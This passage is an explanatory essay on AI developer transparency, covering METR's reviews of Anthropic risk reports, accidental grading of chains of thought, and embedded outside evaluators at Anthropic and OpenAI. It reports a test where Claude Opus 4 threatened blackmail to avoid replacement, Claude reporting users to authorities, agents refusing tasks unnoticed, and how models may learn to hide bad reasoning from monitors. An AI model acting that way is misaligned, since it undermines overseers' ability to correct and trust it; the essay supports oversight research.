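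This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's leaderboard. If Anthropic had regularly published internal scores, outsiders could have noticed the acceleration themselves without learning how Anthropic trained the models. They would still have disagreed about how large it was, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers and may exaggerate progress on ordinary work.

Outsiders would have found it much harder to identify the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Even if the estimate of 12 were accurate, it could still mean that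 the overall pace had only doubled. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, all of the work together would take about half as long.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers must trust its judgement of that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

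His position is close to Ball's, since the public heard that progress had accelerated but not how. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders can't judge whether the acceleration will continue without knowing which methods caused it and how much further those methods can go, and Anthropic wants to keep much of that from rivals. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators examine the evidence without making it public.

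METR's findings also raise the question of when a company must announce that it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation plausibly caused the change. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's report or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

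The disagreement could be about how to count AI's contribution. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its former rate. A company could say that this falls short because AI alone must account for the whole doubling, while a critic could reply that the policy requires only a plausible connection. The choice of baseline also matters, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR warns. Anthropic has a stronger reason to be accurate in a share filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in the filing. But "may imminently meet" would be hard to prove false, and under Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure Anthropic would still decide when to replace it with a definite announcement.

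## Company risk reports with outside review

A company that announces a dangerous new capability can still withhold most of the evidence about the danger. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, proposed in its 2025 essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that companies publish this evidence in risk reports and let outside experts review them. Anthropic has published several such reports since October 2025, so readers can now compare the proposal with practice.

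### What a risk report would contain

In Redwood Research's version, a risk report would contain all the significant non-public information needed to estimate the risk of a catastrophe at the company, now and in the near future. It would cover whether the company had kept its safety commitments and list incidents such as misbehaving models, security breaches and mistakes that could cause harm later if left uncorrected. Employees would give their views on the risks and on upcoming models. The writers would point out dangers they lacked the evidence to rule out, but would not have to estimate the overall level of risk.

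If a company's monitoring software failed for a week and nobody knew what its internal models had done during that time, a risk report would have to include the failure, because anyone estimating the risk would want to know about it. A safety case could omit the failure if its argument did not depend on the software.

Redwood Research worries most about how writing a safety case affects the people who write it. Researchers whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so, and their company will want the argument to make the company look good. The company would probably carry on even if the argument failed. Managers could also press the writers of a risk report to play down problems, but those writers would at least be asked to present the strongest arguments on both sides. Redwood Research considers companies' existing safety policies extremely weak and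 vague, so checking whether a company has followed its own policy would not be enough.

Publicly named outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report. They could request more information and publish their own view of the risk, and the company could respond before release. Redwood Research admits that outsiders are not obviously better judges than a company's own safety staff. But the public can more easily criticise a company for refusing a particular reviewer than for how it chooses an internal team, whose members it may never name. Several groups with different views could also review the same report. Groups might qualify by paying a large deposit or collecting signatures, and their members might agree not to take money from any AI company for five years.

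The company would redact the public version under a policy it had also published. It could remove valuable intellectual property that had little to do with risk, and possibly information that would help someone cause great harm. If a redaction hid something important for judging the risk, the company would have to flag the redaction. Reviewers would check whether each redaction followed the policy and whether it was reasonable. For example, a policy might allow a company to remove all figures on computing power. A reviewer could confirm that the company had followed the policy and still warn readers that the missing figures were the best evidence of how much stronger a new model was.

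Because such reports would be expensive, Redwood Research is open to delaying the full reporting duty until AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast or can do some entry-level technical jobs of 2024. The duty could instead start when nobody can confidently rule out a catastrophe, which Redwood thought was already true at every frontier company. Meanwhile, companies would practise with trial reports, which they could at first keep the right to block.

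A reader commenting on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* asked how anyone would measure algorithmic progress, and worried that companies would use the vague triggers to delay. Anthropic's recent figures support this objection. METR's central estimate of 1.9 times would put the company past the trigger, but it measures progress on benchmarks, which also depends on computing power. A company that wanted to delay could choose a measure that kept it below the trigger.

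### The burden of proof

Supporters of safety cases can object that a developer should have to show that its work is safe, and stop if it cannot. A risk report lets it continue without a good reason to believe the work is safe. The choice of document also affects how people interpret missing evidence. Evidence will be scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. A company cannot complete a safety case without evidence, but if it only has to list known dangers, missing evidence shortens the list and makes the company look safer.

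Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But it expects a focus on safety cases to result mainly in bad safety cases, and doubts that criticism of a bad one would lead anyone to take strong action. It also thinks this focus would make employees less likely to look for signs of danger. As a compromise, it proposes that companies include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it, and announce when they can no longer make a convincing one.

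This reply is persuasive as long as nobody has the power to reject a safety case. If a company needed a regulator's approval to continue its research, a bad argument could stop that research, and the burden of proof would matter much more. A commenter on the essay made a similar point. Another point from the comments favours risk reports for internal models. Companies would probably write safety cases for new releases, but they can write risk reports on a fixed schedule even when they release nothing.

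### Anthropic's 2025 trial

Anthropic's risk reports both collect evidence and argue that the risk is low. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for possible requirements under the company's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

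According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

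Anthropic (2025) redacted text if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read the redacted text. METR found that the redactions were small and all fit the stated reasons. The redacted text concerned how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research.

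The only redactions that affected METR's judgement covered how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed and how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold these details. At METR's request, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it had shared with METR. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates and had to take them on trust.

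METR also saw material not meant for the public version, including sample data from Anthropic's tests and an internal review. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in a test. METR planned to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

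METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to write out a plan before it could deceive people. METR thought a model could learn in training to hide bad motives by habit, and could recognise tests, without writing about either. METR also gave little weight to auditors' success in finding flaws that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained into models. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them revealed little about whether auditors would catch rare ones.

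Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version raised three and nine. The revisions gave readers a better-argued report and a correction about chains of thought, discussed below, but they did not change METR's conclusion.

### The reports of 2026

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its March 2026 summary, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

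Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered several dangers, including sabotage and automated research. METR was much more critical of the section on research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown that everyone considered it unlikely, even though 40% is far from "very low".

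Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, but five had first given other answers. Anthropic contacted those five before reporting the result, and METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries. The survey's introduction told employees that their answers would help rule the danger in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". This design made reassuring answers more likely, which is the bias that Redwood Research feared.

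METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically before it fully automated it. For instance, AI systems might run and analyse every experiment while people chose only the general direction. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this danger.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. A reviewer cannot draw on public use to judge a model that the company keeps to itself. METR's review, published on 8 May, did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had by then been using for more than ten weeks.

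METR published two versions of the review. One assessed the original report, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct its description of the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information. It has since published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies, without giving them a right to approve it.

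Anthropic now publishes such reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report also gives outsiders a measurement of an unreleased model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether its models could diagnose difficult problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would mean a model could fully replace its research staff. Only Anthropic's staff know how well the chosen problems represent their work, so outsiders can't judge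 whether the gap between 62.8% and 85% is as reassuring as it looks.

Other findings were embarrassing. The second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed for three days.

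thezvi had initially been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had volunteered so much bad news, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An outside review could help settle that doubt, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the authority to request one, had not done so when he wrote. METR later published reviews of two sections, on 20 October and 5 November, which was 67 and 83 days after the report came out.

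### Accidental training on chains of thought

The reports have been especially valuable in exposing mistakes in training. In one common method, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader can see the model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, it may give a low score when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then improve its score by cheating less or by cheating without mentioning it. In the second case, monitors that read the chain of thought would miss the cheating.

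In 2025, METR asked Anthropic about pressure on the chains of thought of the models under review. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR requested details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

More cases emerged later. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought) describes a technical error that showed the grader Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples near the end of its training. According to Webull, Anthropic disclosed a figure of at least 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in August, and said that new controls should reduce such leaks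 to below 0.1%.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought hidden from graders during training, and noted how readily the models wrote about their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then built software to search its past training runs and discovered that some of its graders had seen chains of thought too, an error that even specialists had not noticed from the models' behaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the error affected 1.5% of attempts in a part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

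Better tests of the finished models would not reliably solve this. Suppose a tester reads 10,000 chains of thought and finds no mention of a desire for power. The model may have no such desire, or it may have one and have learned not to write about it. To tell which, the tester would need the training records or a version of the model trained without the error. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in its score on a test of how well monitors can use its reasoning, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

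OpenAI also found that seeing the chain of thought did not noticeably change the graders' scores. Redwood Research said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had caused. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could still matter. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received a lower score only in those, that would be 0.0015% of all attempts, or about one in 67,000 (Redwood Research's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic slip). OpenAI's measurements could look normal even if the model learned not to mention a desire for power.

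Whether so few attempts could change a model depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guessed there was about a 3% chance that the error had trained the models to avoid mentioning power-seeking goals or other concerning things. Redwood thought the models' reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress. But developers could miss early evidence of bad goals, and models trained on the affected models' output could inherit the problem.

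Inside the company, the error is much easier to find, because an inspector can read what the grader received. This calculation shows the chance that a random sample would include at least one exposed chain of thought:

| Share of training exposed | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.7% (Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | Over 99.9% |
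| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's new limit) | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% (the smaller error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | 10% |

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error should have taken a few hours, and that preventing it fairly reliably would have taken one person a couple of weeks. To detect small leaks, software could alter only the chain of thought and check whether the score changed. An outside reviewer with access to the training system could run the same test.

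Preventing these leaks would not guarantee honest reasoning, because training on a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood Research warns outsiders against focusing too much on accidental grading and is more concerned that companies repeatedly failed to carry out their own plans. More capable models would make similar failures more dangerous, especially if AI systems were doing most of the development.

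### Reasons not to look

OpenAI found its error because it had built software to look for such errors. A company without that software would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the criticism. Redwood Research worries that transparency could encourage companies not to look. Employees might also share less evidence of danger with each other if an outsider in the company could put it in a public report.

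The reaction to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows that a company can be criticized for disclosing its model's misbehavior. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences for itself, the model often threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. Anthropic published this in a 120-page system card, and headlines said the model "will scheme". Many people on social media also attacked Anthropic for reporting that Claude had informed the authorities about wrongdoing in another test, and some thought users would now distrust the company.

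Goldman feared that other companies would become less open to avoid similar treatment. Her examples do not establish this, because Google's late safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing system card for GPT-4.1 both came before the backlash. The lower scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index are also poor evidence, since the index assessed flagship models as of May 2025. Anthropic later published longer and more embarrassing reports, and OpenAI disclosed its grading error. These cases suggest that the backlash did not stop either company from disclosing problems, but they cannot show which tests a company chose not to run.

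A company may still be tempted not to look for faults. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering a fault themselves, a company that cares only about its reputation will prefer not to look unless exposure would damage its reputation more than 20 times as much as disclosure would. Outsiders are probably much less likely than that to discover accidental training on chains of thought, so even a severe penalty for concealment might have little effect.

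Companies could instead be required to report both the checks they ran and what they found. METR used a checklist to do this for one kind of deception. It asked Anthropic to confirm that the company had not seen the model deliberately fail tests, and that it had run monitoring that should have caught such behaviour. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents, since a claim to have found none means little without good records.

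Redwood Research suggests that governments could require risk reports, so that a candid company would not have to act alone. It also suggests starting with trials in which companies decide what information to release. This might encourage them to look harder for risks at first, but the public would gain little if companies used that control to withhold bad news.

Goldman wants companies and journalists to explain test results better. In the blackmail case, readers needed to know that Anthropic had designed the scenario to force a choice between replacement and manipulation. Clearer explanations might reduce the embarrassment of publishing an alarming result, though they would not help with a real failure such as the missing bioweapon filters.

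A fixed list of checks would also miss mistakes that nobody anticipated, so reviewers need the freedom to ask follow-up questions. METR asked such questions when Anthropic first told it that the pressure on Claude's chains of thought was negligible.

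## Outside assessors working inside the companies

METR could press Anthropic about its risk reports because the company had agreed to the reviews. In early 2026, METR put questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a broader pilot. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had described the plan the previous autumn, which was to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, then combine the results into a public judgement of the industry. The pilot covered February and March, and METR published the outcome in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

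According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without humans knowing.

### A questionnaire for four companies

Cotra, who helped run the pilot, describes on Planned Obsolescence how METR obtained its information. METR first had to decide what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write questions to get the information it needed. Each question had to be obviously relevant to misalignment. METR's contacts passed the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received a formal reply. The companies could also redact anything they had shared before METR published it.

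This procedure worked well enough for narrow questions. METR asked whether any models used an architecture that let them reason in neuralese instead of readable text, and all four companies said no. A false answer would have been risky because the company's own engineers would have recognised it. But the answers covered only the models that existed at the time, and the companies could adopt neuralese later.

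METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, because the question had no obvious connection to a particular danger. A friend of Cotra's compared the pilot to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" An honest owner would not mention an unlocked door that he believed was locked. Similarly, if METR had asked OpenAI whether graders could see the models' chains of thought before the company built software to search its past training runs, OpenAI might have sincerely but wrongly answered that they could not.

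The redactions also delayed the analysis. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the report. Once the redactions were complete, the group could talk to other researchers, who immediately raised considerations it had missed. Those researchers might have suggested better questions if they had seen the answers earlier. Cotra expects to have to settle for outside auditors instead of total research transparency, and is most hopeful about placing them inside the companies.

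### What an assessor can find from inside

An embedded assessor works inside a company, with access close to an employee's, and does not need to know in advance which questions matter. Suppose she is checking the records of a training run and notices that a monitor stopped working for two days. She can look up the incident report, read the monitor's code and ask the engineer who was on duty what happened. A questionnaire would have revealed the failure only if she had thought to ask about it.

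Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Tests of a finished model cannot show either.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, gives three general reasons why late tests are not enough: some of the worst risks come from internal use, many depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion.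 But the first two reasons are hard to dispute, since no test of a model can show whether the company's monitors were switched on.

METR tried embedded work on a small scale before any company promised it. In an exercise METR reported in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. He found several weaknesses that were new to the company, according to METR's list of updates. Confidentiality was so strict that he could not tell his own manager how the work was going, and according to Planned Obsolescence, he gave nothing away in their regular meetings during those three weeks. He could find things that no questionnaire would have, but nobody else at METR could point out a test he had forgotten or a result he had misread.

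One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They too found weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published.

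OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not reveal on their own where it had done so. Redwood Research had itself proposed in 2025 that companies should flag any redaction that hides something important. This summary had no such flag, so readers could not tell whether it left out the worst problem or only some technical details.

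### Anthropic admits METR

Both companies made much larger promises in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan to slow the industry down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also calls for independent outside assessment.

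Anthropic announced its first partner six days after the pledge. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

The more significant appointment came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

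Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, but says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. Whether a model reasons in neuralese is a question about its architecture, so without that approval the team might have to take Anthropic's answer on trust, as METR did in the pilot.

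Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR published its own proposed conditions the day before the announcement, including private interviews with staff and prompt publication.

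These rights do not guarantee that readers will see the evidence. For example, Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review still covered most of METR's best evidence.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced on 16 November that its assessors would be Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says they will get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. Each group has its own subject and terms.

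Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

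Apollo will publish two reports under terms described in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said the company had ignored an alarm from a monitor, Apollo could report this if it found evidence of it in the logs. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that employees are best placed to supply.

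Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misbehaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will see the raw chains of thought of a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, along with many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

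Transluce cannot publish any results about models that remain internal. Outsiders know least about these models, so the pilot will do little to close the gap between what OpenAI and the public know. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might act on it. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

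METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that a developer also let outsiders study incidents inside the company, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal on alignment. METR may also do a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, if the two can agree on its scope.

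Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

Critics said the four pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff at all. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees who want to report a problem discreetly are unlikely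 to do so under those rules.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the announcement a retreat. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Dismissals on those grounds could make remaining staff more cautious with the assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access shortly before he left, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Former employees may have a grievance, but Transluce, which accepted OpenAI's terms, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

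OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is right about the lack of standards, but Altman had set a fairly clear one by comparing the assessors' access to an employee's, and OpenAI had not met it by December. The pilots still give outsiders much more to work with than a questionnaire would, especially the raw transcripts from training.

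### Who controls publication

The right to publish has improved a great deal since METR's early work. In 2023, its predecessor tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and METR later asked people not to describe those tests as audits. Even in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) told its readers. The arrangements of 2026 compare as follows:

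| Arrangement in 2026 | What assessors could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, February to March | Internal models and vetted written answers | Companies could redact what they had shared |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw chains of thought and updated written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary only, with no independent right to reveal redactions |
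| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except architecture and a few other subjects | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, records and staff | Redactions on request, which Apollo can discuss, and limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions on request, and no results on internal-only models |

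Assessors' right to disclose the limits on their work is valuable because a company can refuse requests without consequence if nobody may mention the refusals. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused to give it the results of a particular test, journalists and legislators can ask why.

### Goodwill, money and secrecy

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Unless a law requires audits, a company can end the relationship or offer worse terms next time, so an assessor who hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, even when the contract allows it to publish. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

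Companies also influence who assesses them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security and confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when people will handle unreleased models, but it could also keep out a knowledgeable critic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support the criticism.

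The assessors have very different sources of funding. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. In late 2025 it said it could use about $5 million for each of its three main programmes in 2026. By August it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can easily afford to refuse the companies' money. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

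Accenture's position is much weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Congress set a precedent in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, when it barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies whose accounts they audit. Clients still pay their auditors, so payment may be tolerable if an assessor has little else to lose by offending the company, but Accenture could also lose its partnership with Anthropic.

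Another possible conflict is that a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it, even if it has already declined once. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Secrecy might also stop assessors from sharing warnings with one another. The companies fear that assessors will carry their methods to rivals, so assessors have set up strict internal barriers. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's team at Anthropic works apart even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. If the team found a fault that OpenAI probably shared, these rules might stop it from warning METR's staff at OpenAI.

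The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an assessor with access to several frontier developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Tighter barriers reduce this risk but recreate the problem Cotra described, that too few people can discuss the evidence.

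Six assessors may be too few in any case. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about the volume. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. If all six assessors did nothing but read them, at ten minutes each for 40 hours a week, they would get through 1,440, or 1.4%. If they chose the transcripts at random, they would have about an even chance of seeing a type of misbehaviour that appeared in 50 of that week's transcripts, but they would almost certainly miss one that appeared only once.

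Assessors can improve these odds by using AI to sort the transcripts. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to rely heavily on AI agents for this, and warned that the agents had much worse judgement than people. A small team is therefore better suited to checking whether a company's own monitoring works than to repeating it. In the three-week exercises, one or two people did this kind of check.

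### Levels of access

Employee-like access can mean different things, so several groups have tried to define levels of access. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means. Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as raw chains of thought, and white-box access extends to the weights and the numbers the model computes as it works.

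This scale covers little of an assessor's access to the company. An evaluator with white-box access could search a model's internal activity for signs of deception without knowing that staff had given the model permission to change the company's security software. METR's October proposal covers more of what an embedded assessor needs. Under it, assessors would have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

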